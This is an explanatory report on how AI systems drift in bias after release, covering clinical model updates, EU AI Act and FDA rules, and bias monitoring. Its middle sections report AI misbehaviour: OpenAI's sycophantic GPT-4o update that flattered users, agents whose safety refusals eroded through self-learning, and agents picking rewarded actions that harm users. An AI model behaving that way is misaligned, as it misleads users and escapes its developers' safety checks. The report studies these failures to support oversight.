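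Retraining can also reverse predictions for individual patients without changing any gap between groups, because reversals in opposite directions within a group cancel out. Bilionis and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if more than a fifth of the patient's predictions flipped between consecutive model versions. They found that 5.4% of patients from lower-income households were unstable, compared with 3.6% from higher-income households. The difference by age was larger, with 4.2% of older children unstable compared with 1.3% of younger children.

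A safety feature added another disparity. The researchers had the system withhold its prediction when a case looked unlike anything in the training data, leaving a clinician to decide alone. About 8.4% of patients from lower-income households had more than a tenth of their weekly predictions withheld, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income households.

### Adding data that only some people have

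Some updates give a model a new source of information as well as new cases. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated such an update with 78,475 visits to a US emergency department. Three hours after each patient arrived, a model estimated the patient's chance of needing hospital admission. The 20% of visits with the highest scores went on an alert list. The original model used inputs such as age, vital signs and the urgency staff assigned on arrival. The researchers compared two updates trained on the same patients. One kept these inputs, and the other added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by the three-hour point.

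| Share of admitted patients on the alert list | Retrained on old inputs | Lab results added | Lab results added, with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All admitted patients | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Patients with lab results | 37.5% | 41.6% | 39.8% |
| Patients without lab results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |

Adding lab results made the list better overall but nearly useless for patients who had not yet had lab tests. An average test set contained about 889 of these untested patients who went on to need admission. The list included about 167 of them after ordinary retraining and 38 after the update that added lab results. For each untested patient it lost, the list gained about three tested ones.

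The main cause was that doctors order tests for patients who look ill, so the model learned to treat a missing test as a sign of low risk. Siddappa and colleagues checked this by giving the model only whether each patient had results, not what they were, which cut the share of untested patients on the list from 18.8% to 9.6%. When they replaced the lab results with random numbers and gave no indication of who had been tested, the share was still 18.7%. The harm therefore came from information that did predict admission.

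The update would have passed a calibration check, because it brought predictions for untested patients much closer to their actual admission rate. The model with the old inputs predicted that 33.9% of them would need admission, the model with lab results predicted 26.7%, and 22.7% did. Freezing the old model for untested patients would not have protected them either. When the researchers did this and used new scores for everyone else, the list still caught only 13.9% of the untested patients who needed admission, because tested patients had moved above them.

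Discrimination law does not protect untested patients as a group, but hospitals test some groups more slowly than others. In this emergency department, 79% of Black patients and 85% of White patients had lab results within three hours. At a second hospital the figures were 62% and 69%. Siddappa and colleagues wrote down their predictions for the second hospital before training any model on its data, and all of them held. The share of untested patients on the admission list fell from 22.6% to 4.9% there, and among Black patients it fell from 14.9% to 1.6%. The advance predictions make this finding more secure than those of the two retraining studies, although it too comes from old records and not from a hospital that made the change.

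The most effective remedy reserved for untested patients the same share of the alert list that they had after ordinary retraining. This restored their chances as a group and lowered the overall catch rate by 0.3 points. But it did not determine which untested patients got the places, and at the first hospital the list still caught only 11.7% of the untested Black patients who needed admission, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining.

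### An update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented failure of a live update involved GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, ChatGPT. OpenAI released a new version of the model on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

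*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training the new version. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward favoured agreement. OpenAI concluded that the new reward had also weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

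The new version passed its checks before release because none of them measured sycophancy. It did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users who received it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it repeated the error in the training signal. If people reward flattery when they rate answers, they are likely to reward it again when they compare versions.

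The change affected users in general, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't compare groups, so the case is not evidence of bias drift. It is still relevant to bias monitoring because the same gap in testing could let a disparity through. A lender that checks an update only for default rates and customer satisfaction could release a version that rejects far more good applicants from one group. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days because it was visible in single conversations and users complained publicly, but someone would have to compare many lending decisions to notice a difference in approval rates.

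### Agents that remember prejudiced users

An agent with long-term memory can change its behaviour even when there is no new version to test. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, measured group bias in such agents. They wrote 3,776 decision scenarios covering nine characteristics, including race, gender, age, religion and income. In each scenario, the agent scores a person from 0 to 100 on, for example, expected salary or trustworthiness as a borrower. Versions of a scenario differ only in the person's group, so any consistent difference in scores is due to group membership.

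The researchers combined six language models with three memory designs. Mem0 stores past exchanges and retrieves those most similar to the current request. LangMem organises memories into clusters, and Letta moves them in and out of the model's working text, much as an operating system manages a computer's memory. Each agent answered 100 exam questions from a simulated user and stored every exchange. After every 20 questions, the researchers tested the agent on the decision scenarios. During these tests it could read its memory but not add to it, so that testing would not affect later results.

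For each characteristic, Ma and colleagues calculated how far apart the groups' average scores were:

bias score = √[ (1/K) × Σ (average for the group − mean of all the group averages)² ]

The sum runs over all K groups. For example, before any conversation, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 gave average scores of 80.8 to people aged 23, 71.8 to people aged 35 and 59.9 to people aged 62. The mean of the three is 70.8, and the bias score is 8.5. The paper calls this a variance, but it is a standard deviation, so it is in the same units as the scores. Like an absolute gap, it has no sign, so it can miss a reversal.

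The researchers injected the bias that ended up in the agents' memories. In the main runs, another language model rewrote 10%, 20% or 30% of the exam questions so that the user revealed a prejudice in passing. One template describes a worker over 50 who fails at a task because of old habits, while a younger colleague solves it easily. The underlying question stayed the same and had nothing to do with the prejudice. These runs therefore test whether an agent absorbs its users' bias and applies it to other people.

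Some of the agents became more biased. The table shows how much the bias score, averaged over the nine characteristics, had grown after 80 questions, 30% of which contained a prejudice. The last two columns concern a countermeasure called memory tagging.

| Model and memory design | No countermeasure | Tagging by DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tagging by Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | +5.65 | +2.55 | +6.25 |
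| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | +2.31 | +1.05 | +1.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | +1.72 | +0.98 | +1.75 |
| Claude Haiku 3, Mem0 | +0.72 | +0.35 | +0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 3, LangMem | +2.43 | +1.10 | +2.55 |
| Claude Haiku 3, Letta | +0.23 | +0.12 | +0.21 |

The memory design affected bias as much as the model did, so an audit of the language model alone would miss the memory design's effect. DeepSeek's bias grew more than three times as much with Mem0 as with Letta, and Claude's grew ten times as much with LangMem as with Letta.

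Ma and colleagues emphasise that bias barely grew in GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, whose developers keep the parameters private, but grew more in the large models with public parameters. They suggest that commercial developers train their models more strictly for safety. Their own figures weaken this explanation, because Claude Haiku 3 is also private and its bias grew slightly more than DeepSeek's when both used LangMem. Llama-3.2-3B, a small public model, resisted the bias well. The researchers think this is because it makes less use of its memory, a plausible explanation that they did not test.

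A model can be very biased even if its bias does not grow. Before any conversation, Gemini-3-Flash gave people with high incomes an average score of 92.7 and people with low incomes 32.6, a gap of 60 points. DeepSeek's scores were 90.2 and 49.1. An auditor who measured only growth in bias would still rate Gemini-3-Flash highly.

#### When users show no prejudice

Ma and colleagues also ran the agents with no injected bias, so that the simulated user asked only the original exam questions. Only this condition could show whether memory makes an agent more biased on its own. The paper plots the results but gives no numbers for them and does not discuss them separately. Its numerical evidence for growing bias comes entirely from runs with prejudiced users, so it does not measure what happens to an agent whose users are neutral.

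#### Spread from one kind of bias to another

In a further experiment, the researchers injected one kind of prejudice at a time and measured its effect on the other eight characteristics. The bias score rose in 70.19% of these comparisons. For example, contempt for poor people often went together with lower scores for racial minorities in hiring. Prejudice against older workers, however, often reduced other biases, perhaps because it made the agent concentrate on speed and efficiency.

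The 70.19% figure counts increases of any size. If the injected prejudice had no effect on other characteristics, chance would still produce an increase about half the time, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. Bias could also rise for reasons unrelated to the prejudice, such as the growing amount of text in memory. A comparison with the neutral-user runs could separate these explanations, but the paper does not report one.

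#### Tagging biased memories

Ma and colleagues first tried to reduce bias with a standing instruction to ignore stereotypes and judge people on merit. With LangMem, this reduced the growth in bias by only 4% for DeepSeek and 15% for Claude, partly because the agents began to favour disadvantaged groups, which the bias score also counts as bias.

Memory tagging is a more specific method, in which a separate model with no memory of its own reads the stored passages and attaches a warning to any that seem prejudiced. The warning names the kind of bias and the group it favours, so the agent can treat the passage as a user's opinion and not as a fact. When DeepSeek-V3.1 did the tagging, the growth in bias fell by 43% to 55%. When Llama-3.2-3B did it, the growth hardly changed on average and increased slightly in three of the six cases. The small model had been a safe agent because prejudice in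 its own memory had little effect on it, and this same insensitivity may have made it worse at identifying prejudiced passages.

Even the better tagger only slowed the growth in bias. DeepSeek with Mem0 still gained 2.55 points over 80 questions. Tagging helped in 72.6% of the combinations of injected and measured bias. The researchers tested it only on prejudices they had written from templates, which may be easier to recognise than those of real users.

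### Agents that change while doing harmless work

Two studies without prejudiced users tested whether self-evolving agents, which improve by learning from their own experience, can drift when nobody is pushing them to. The neutral-user runs leave this question open. Both studies measured whether the agents remained safe, for instance whether they still refused harmful requests. They did not compare groups of people, so their relevance to bias is indirect.

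Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks on websites and in simulated homes. The agents saved short notes on how they had completed the tasks and consulted these notes later, while the underlying language models stayed unchanged. The researchers then tested the agents on harmful requests. The agents carried out more of these requests after gaining experience in all 21 combinations of seven models and three tests, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. On a test of web tasks, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

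The notes contained nothing harmful, but they described how to finish a task and never when to decline one, which made the agents more likely to act. To check whether any longer text would have the same effect, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of equal length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful requests, close to its original rate. Agents became less safe when they consulted more notes at once, and they did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps.

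Adding notes about requests that the agents had refused limited the damage but also led them to refuse legitimate tasks. A similar trade-off might affect a lender's agent. Notes about past unfairness to one group could make it overcorrect, as the agents in Ma and colleagues' study did when told in general terms to be fair.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for any self-directed change that takes an agent in an unintended and harmful direction. They found it in agents that retrained their own models, stored memories, built tools or reorganised their own procedures. In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds solving ordinary programming problems and saving the strategies that worked. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it completed successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

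In another experiment, the same researchers wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory held past actions and the feedback each had received. A customer-service agent, for example, might see that refunds had earned high ratings and start offering them to customers who had not asked for one. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models chose the action with the best record even though it harmed the user or the business. The researchers designed the cases to invite this choice, so the percentage does not indicate how often models would make it in ordinary use.

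In one result that comes closer to bias, an agent that operates a computer at first refused harmful or biased instructions, but carried them out after training on tasks it selected for itself. Shao and colleagues present this as an example and give no separate rate for biased instructions. The result suggests that an agent can lose a protection against discrimination while learning something unrelated, but it does not show that the agent treated any group worse without being told to.

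The same mechanism could plausibly cause disparities between groups. Suppose a loan agent saves notes only on files it processed quickly, and applicants from group B more often have unusual paperwork. Its memory would fill with examples from group A, and it might handle B's files worse, even though no note mentioned either group. Neither study tested anything like this. An operator could test for it by running a probe set of loan files after each batch of new notes, in versions that differ only in the applicant's group.

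How often this kind of drift occurs is also unknown. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that keeps changes that worked well locally but neglects the conditions under which they were safe. They call this "a possible mechanism of endogenous drift", meaning drift that starts inside the agent and needs no attacker. The word "possible" fits the present evidence, because the experiments show that agents can drift on harmless work but used test environments and tasks chosen by researchers. None measured how common such drift is among agents in real use.

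Chen and colleagues also found little evidence on how to repair an agent once it has drifted. OpenAI could return ChatGPT to an earlier version because the faulty update was a single, identifiable change. But an agent may have used a bad note to write other notes, procedures or tools, which remain after the original is deleted. The survey therefore recommends testing an agent again after it has resumed learning, because a problem that seemed fixed may return.

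## Why do regulators place extra duties on systems that adapt after release?

Regulators approve a product based on tests of it. A drug's tests stay relevant because the manufacturer keeps making the same drug, but once a self-optimising system updates, it is no longer the system the regulator examined. EU law and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both address this by letting developers describe expected changes before release. The EU's AI Act also imposes duties concerning feedback loops and monitoring.

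### What an approval is evidence of

Suppose a lender's model passes a fairness test in January with an approval gap of 10 points. The test is good evidence about January's model and applicants like January's, but by June, after five monthly updates, it is only indirect evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on what the updates changed, which is hard to judge from the size of the update or from average performance. For instance, the lab-result update that Siddappa and colleagues studied improved the alert list overall but made it nearly useless for untested patients.

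Part of this argument also applies to frozen models, since gaps widened even in the surgical models that Davis and colleagues left unchanged. Test results go out of date for any model, but an adaptive system also changes through its own updates.

Adaptive systems can also change faster than a regulator can review them. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, point out that software is quick and easy to update, while drugs and traditional medical devices are often difficult to update. They add that manufacturers have sometimes changed products for financial reasons, such as extending a patent or making it hard for competitors to compare their products with one that keeps changing. Regulators therefore can't assume that an update is an improvement.

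### How small permitted losses add up

A regulator could require a check before every update, but the protection this gives depends on which earlier version the developer uses for comparison. Suppose each update may widen the lender's approval gap by at most half a point compared with the version just before it. If G₀ is the original gap and G₂₀ is the gap after twenty updates, then

G₂₀ ≤ G₀ + 20 × 0.5 = G₀ + 10

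The gap can grow from 10 points to 20 while every update passes. With weekly updates it could grow by 26 points in a year.

This is the worst case, in which every update moves the gap in the same direction. If each update instead moved the gap half a point up or down at random, most of the movements would cancel out, and the typical change after twenty updates would be about 2.2 points (0.5 × √20). Feedback loops make the worst case more plausible because they can push successive updates in the same direction.

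Comparing each version with a fixed one removes the problem. If no version's gap may be more than half a point wider than the original's, the total increase is at most half a point, however many updates there are.

Drug researchers call a gradual loss of effectiveness across successive drugs "bio-creep". A company can sometimes win approval for a new drug by showing that it is non-inferior, meaning not worse than an existing drug by more than a set margin. If each new drug then becomes the standard of comparison for the next, a series of slightly worse drugs can pass, and the last may be much worse than the first.

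Feng and colleagues simulated the same process for diagnostic software. A developer repeatedly proposed new models, and an automatic rule approved or rejected each one using data from new patients. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick people whom the model correctly flags) and specificity (the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears). An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one rose.

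In one simulation, each proposal made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the developer alternated which measure got worse. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the model before it, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the final sensitivity, which was almost identical to the final specificity in every case.

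| Rule for approving an update | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 79% | 70% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 72% | 80% |
| Compare with the first version | 78% | 75% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78% | 80% |

Comparing each update with the first version prevented bio-creep because any loss already allowed counted against later updates. But this rule protects only the original level of performance. In the second simulation, the model improved well beyond its first version and then lost about half of the gain, yet the rule still approved about 42 updates. Only the comparison with every approved version worked well in both simulations. Under that rule, the lender could not approve a new version whose gap exceeded the smallest gap of any approved version by more than half a point.

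The simulations show that bio-creep can happen, but they do not show how often it does, because the researchers designed the first one to provoke it. They also found that their strictest rules failed when large changes in the population kept reversing which of two models was better. The rule that compared updates with every approved version then accepted models that were only temporarily better. Final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for a model that was never updated, although average sensitivity over the whole run was closer, at 69% and 71%.

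A fixed baseline can also become too lenient. If salaried jobs became scarcer in group B and the lender's original model now produced a gap of 15 points on today's applicants, an updated model with a gap of 15.5 points would pass a comparison with the original. The lender therefore needs to limit the gap itself as well as how far an update may depart from the original model.

### How the EU's AI Act treats adaptive systems

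The AI Act classes systems as high-risk by their use, not by whether they adapt. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as credit scoring, sorting CVs, scoring exams and robot-assisted surgery. A frozen credit-scoring model is therefore high-risk, while a music recommender that retrains every hour is not. A high-risk system that also adapts after release carries extra duties.

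#### Feedback loops

Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. They must also take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops.

Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student paper on the Act, criticises "as far as possible" as too vague. The phrase sounds stricter than the Act's general standard for reducing risks, "as far as technically feasible", but it doesn't tell a lender how much to spend on breaking a feedback loop. The lender could make exploratory loans to 1% or 5% of the applicants it would otherwise reject, and the wording doesn't settle which is enough.

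The Act also does not define "continue to learn". The phrase clearly covers a model that adjusts itself after each case, but it is less clear whether it also covers a model that engineers retrain once a month, or an agent that stores notes while its language model stays frozen. All three can be part of a feedback loop.

#### Changes that require a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements and which many providers may carry out themselves. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

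- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters its intended purpose.

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. A lender might document a plan to retrain its model each month on the latest two years of loans, using the same inputs, and to keep the old model if the true-positive rate gap grows by more than one point. Updates that follow this plan would need no new assessment. Adding applicants' location data would fall outside the plan, so the lender would have to check whether it affected compliance.

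A predetermined change does not need a new assessment, but it must still meet the Act's other requirements. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, so a planned update that made a system much less accurate for one group could put the provider in breach.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, tests the definition on software that a retailer uses to rank job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to assess current staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial unless the initial assessment anticipated it. Other cases are less clear:

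- The retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly affects accuracy.

Any of these changes could widen a disparity. Whether they count as substantial depends heavily on what the provider covered in the initial assessment, and Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A provider that describes its future changes in broad terms can avoid later assessments. The Act gives no figure for how much a disparity may grow before compliance is affected, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

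#### Monitoring after release

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including systems that do not learn after release, to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime to check that it still complies. Part of the official explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, is that monitoring lets providers deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn.

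The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template. The original Act required the Commission to impose a common template, but legislators dropped this requirement to give providers more flexibility. The change may make it harder to compare providers' monitoring results.

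The same law makes it easier to measure bias. An operator can't calculate a gap between ethnic groups without knowing or estimating who belongs to which group, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The new Article 4a extends this permission to the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. It mentions cases in which outputs influence future inputs. It does not oblige these additional organisations to look for bias.

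One of the conditions is difficult to apply to adaptive systems. Organisations must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deman, discussing the same condition in the original Act, notes that bias monitoring is continuous, so it is hard to say when the bias has been corrected. A lender that deleted the data after fixing one version might have none left to test the next.

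#### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready, and the amending law postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date on which the amendment took effect. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

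| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

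This exemption could discourage useful updates. A company with an old credit-scoring model can stay outside the high-risk rules by leaving the model alone, even if its disparities grow, but the rules may apply if the company redesigns the model to reduce them. It is harder to tell whether routine retraining would trigger the rules. A recital of the AI Act treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Whether a change meets that test depends on what the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment, which many older systems never had.

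### Change control plans for medical devices in the United States

The FDA historically approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which do not change after approval, and required a separate review for later updates. In 2019 it proposed that a company submit a list of the changes it expected to make and a protocol for making them safely. Once the agency approved both, the company could make those changes without further review. Feng and colleagues noted that the proposal did not specify how to decide, within a protocol, which updates were acceptable, and designed their approval rules to fill this gap.

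Congress gave the idea a legal basis in December 2022, under the name "predetermined change control plan". The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

- **A description of modifications** lists the specific changes that the company intends to make.
- **A modification protocol** explains how the company will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, including the results that the new version must achieve.
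- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of unintended bias.

The impact assessment should compare the modified device with the unmodified one and consider the combined effect of all planned changes. Both recommendations help against bio-creep, because a company that follows them can't assess each update on its own. They are not binding, however, and a company still has to choose which groups to compare and how large a difference to tolerate.

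A plan can include updates the software makes automatically, so the framework allows devices that keep learning. Wu and colleagues found reports of retraining for very few approved devices, so there is little experience of how well this works.

### Do the extra duties make sense?

#### Freezing a model also causes harm

If updating a model brings extra paperwork, some developers will update less often, and people will keep using models that no longer fit the population. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, a developer kept retraining the same kind of model on a growing set of patient records. The version that was never updated detected 57% of sick people, while the versions under every other rule ended up detecting about 95%. The initial model had learned from only 20 patients, so most real developers would gain less from updating.

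Requiring each update to pass a comparison with all approved versions also slowed improvement. Sensitivity averaged about 83% over the whole run under this rule, compared with 92% when the developer released every update. The final results were almost the same, but patients would have had a worse test in the meantime.

This argument is a strong reason not to require a full new approval for every update, which is why both the EU and the FDA allow predetermined changes. It has little force against monitoring, because a developer can monitor a system without delaying updates. The people who benefit from faster updates may also not be the people who bear the risk.

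#### Adaptiveness is a poor measure of risk

A frozen model can be far more biased than one that learns. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, gave people very different scores depending on their income before it had stored any memories. A regulator who checked only adaptive systems would miss a biased frozen model.

The government of New South Wales, Australia, drew a different line in its 2022 AI Assurance Framework, since revised and renamed the AI Assessment Framework. The 2022 version distinguished operational systems, which prompt or take action and often use live data, from systems that only analyse historical data. It treated an operational system as likely to be high-risk if it used real-time data to make or recommend decisions that could harm someone. Its example of a low-risk operational system was a sign that shows when the next bus will arrive.

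A system can operate on live data without learning from it. Under the New South Wales test, a frozen credit model that scores today's applicants is operational, while a model that retrains every night but only produces research statistics is not. The test therefore identifies systems that can do immediate harm. Regulators also need a separate test for adaptiveness, to identify systems whose old test results may no longer apply.

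The AI Act mostly avoids the objection because it assigns risk by use and adds the duties on learning afterwards, but it is still open to a narrower version. A lender can raise its required score without its model learning anything, and the change can affect approvals as much as retraining would. The definition of substantial modification handles this case better than Article 15(4) because it applies to any change, whatever the technique.

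#### Plans cannot foresee every change

A developer can plan its own updates but not all of their effects on other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses this estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The developer of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a predetermined plan, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the same score now corresponds to a different level of risk, and the other two systems may work worse even though nobody has changed them.

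A plan can be useful without predicting every update. It can set limits on the results, such as a maximum disparity gap, and require the developer to return to an earlier version if an update exceeds them. These limits would apply even to updates with unexpected causes, but they protect only against harms that the developer measures. A plan built around OpenAI's checks, for example, would still have let through the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

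Feng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on statistical grounds, because their approval rules cannot control errors indefinitely without holding back too many good updates. They suggest that human experts could carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years, while an automatic rule handles the updates in between. The reviewers could look for problems the original plan did not cover and reset the baseline if the population had changed.

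Agents are the hardest case, because even their purpose can change. A company might give its staff a general-purpose assistant that can plan tasks and use other software, and the assistant might start comparing job candidates even though nobody set it up for recruitment. Schnurr argues that the Act's rule on changes of purpose suits this case poorly, because it assumes that someone decides to use a system in a new way. The assistant would also have no initial conformity assessment to be compared with, because nobody had classed it as high-risk.

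## What does routine monitoring for bias involve?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them but does not specify a method, and no standard one exists. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants complained about a lack of standards and said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". But for a system that makes decisions about people, the basic steps are clear enough. The operator records decisions, finds out which groups people belong to, collects outcomes, compares the groups' rates and works out why any gap has changed, and somebody needs the authority to act on the result.

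### Recording decisions

For every application, a lender should store the inputs exactly as the model received them, the score, the decision, and the versions of the model and threshold used. To find out later whether an update caused a change, the lender will need to run another version of the model on the same inputs.

*Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* recommends keeping a registry of released models and checking them with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a model's file. If the lender stores the hash with each decision, it can prove which model made the decision and restore that model if an update goes wrong.

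The log should also record when staff overrule the model. Suppose the model recommends approving 50% of group A and 40% of group B, but loan officers change some decisions and the final rates are 51% and 37%. The officers' changes have widened the gap from 10 percentage points to 14, and retraining the model would not fix that. Retraining might make the gap worse if the officers' decisions became training data. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, advises teams to examine the whole decision process and not only the algorithm.

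Detailed logs create a privacy risk. Rao and colleagues point out that timestamps and activity records can identify a person even without a name. A lender can reduce the risk by keeping group membership in a separate file, linked to the decisions by a code that few people can use.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

The simplest way to learn people's race or other group membership is to ask them, although some will not answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. In some places the law prevents asking. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that US lenders must record applicants' race for mortgages but generally may not collect it for other loans.

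US regulators have therefore inferred race from surnames and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two published statistics:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and that 0.1% of all members of A and 0.3% of all members of B live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The probability that the applicant belongs to B is then (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 67%. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is wrong wherever relatives live near each other.

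#### Errors in inferred groups

Wrong labels mix the groups and usually make the gap look smaller. If 10% of the people labelled A really belong to B, and 20% of those labelled B really belong to A, true approval rates of 50% and 40% appear as 49% and 42%. As long as the labelling errors are unrelated to approval within each group,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share wrongly labelled A − share wrongly labelled B)

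Here the measured gap is 7 points, while the true gap is 10. If the true gap grew by 5 points, the measured gap would grow by only 3.5, and an alarm set to trigger at 4 points of growth would not go off.

Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose the method recognises members of B who live in poor districts but mislabels better-off members as A. If the lender approves 35% of the poorer members and 45% of the better-off ones, the measured gap is close to 15 points, although the true gap is 10. Xin and colleagues cite mortgage studies that found errors in both directions. Their own analysis linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to local car-insurance premiums and found that labelling errors varied with an area's racial mix and economic conditions.

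The worst case for a monitor is a labelling error that changes over time. If members of group B move into new neighbourhoods, group labels inferred from neighbourhood become less accurate, and the measured gap between groups drifts even though the lender treats everyone as before. Asking a small sample of applicants about their group each year would show whether the labels are becoming less accurate.

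Using the probabilities directly can help. An applicant with a 67% probability of being in group B then counts as two thirds of a person in that group. Assigning each person to a single group makes the result depend on an arbitrary cut-off. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested a probability-based estimate on US census income data, where the true race was known but hidden from the method. For the combination of racial differences that the data identified best, the estimate was 0.034 and the true figure was 0.028. However, the standard error was 0.017, which is too large for tracking a change of 0.01 or 0.02.

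#### Trusted intermediaries and the EU rule

A lender can also leave group data with a trusted intermediary, such as a statistics office. The lender sends coded decision records, and the intermediary returns approval rates by group without revealing who belongs to which group. This stops the lender from using the data in its decisions, but makes it harder to investigate individual cases.

In the EU, a lender that uses sensitive data to detect bias must meet the conditions in Article 4a of the AI Act, set out in the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Sensitive data include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, which lenders can monitor under ordinary data protection rules. A lender that infers ethnicity from names must meet the same conditions, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive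 characteristic are also sensitive.

Processing sensitive data must be "strictly necessary". The European Commission had proposed the weaker standard of "necessary", but the Council and the Parliament raised it, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). An organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also pseudonymise the sensitive data, limit and document access, and record in writing why it needed the data.

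Another condition bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data. Read literally, this prevents a lender that has collected ethnicity data from sending it to an intermediary. The lender might avoid the problem by sending only its decisions to a body that already holds the ethnicity data, but that body would need its own legal basis for using that data.

The lender must eventually delete the data, so it should first run all the comparisons it expects to need. After deleting the data, it can keep only the groups' overall rates.

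### Dealing with late and missing outcomes

Approval rates are available immediately, but a one-year loan has no final outcome for a year. If the lender counted all defaults to date in December, borrowers from March would have had nine months to default and those from October only two, which would make the newest model look safest. It should compare loans at the same age, for example by the share in default after six months. While it waits for those results, it can watch for changes in the inputs, such as a rising share of self-employed applicants in one group. Such changes suggest where to look, but they don't show that anyone has been treated worse.

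Rejected applicants have no outcomes at all unless the lender makes some exploratory loans. Suppose 1,000 people from group B apply and the lender approves 300, of whom 179 repay. It also lends to a random 5% of the 700 it would have rejected, which is 35 people, and seven of them repay. Each exploratory loan stands for 20 rejected applicants, so about 140 of the 700 would have repaid:

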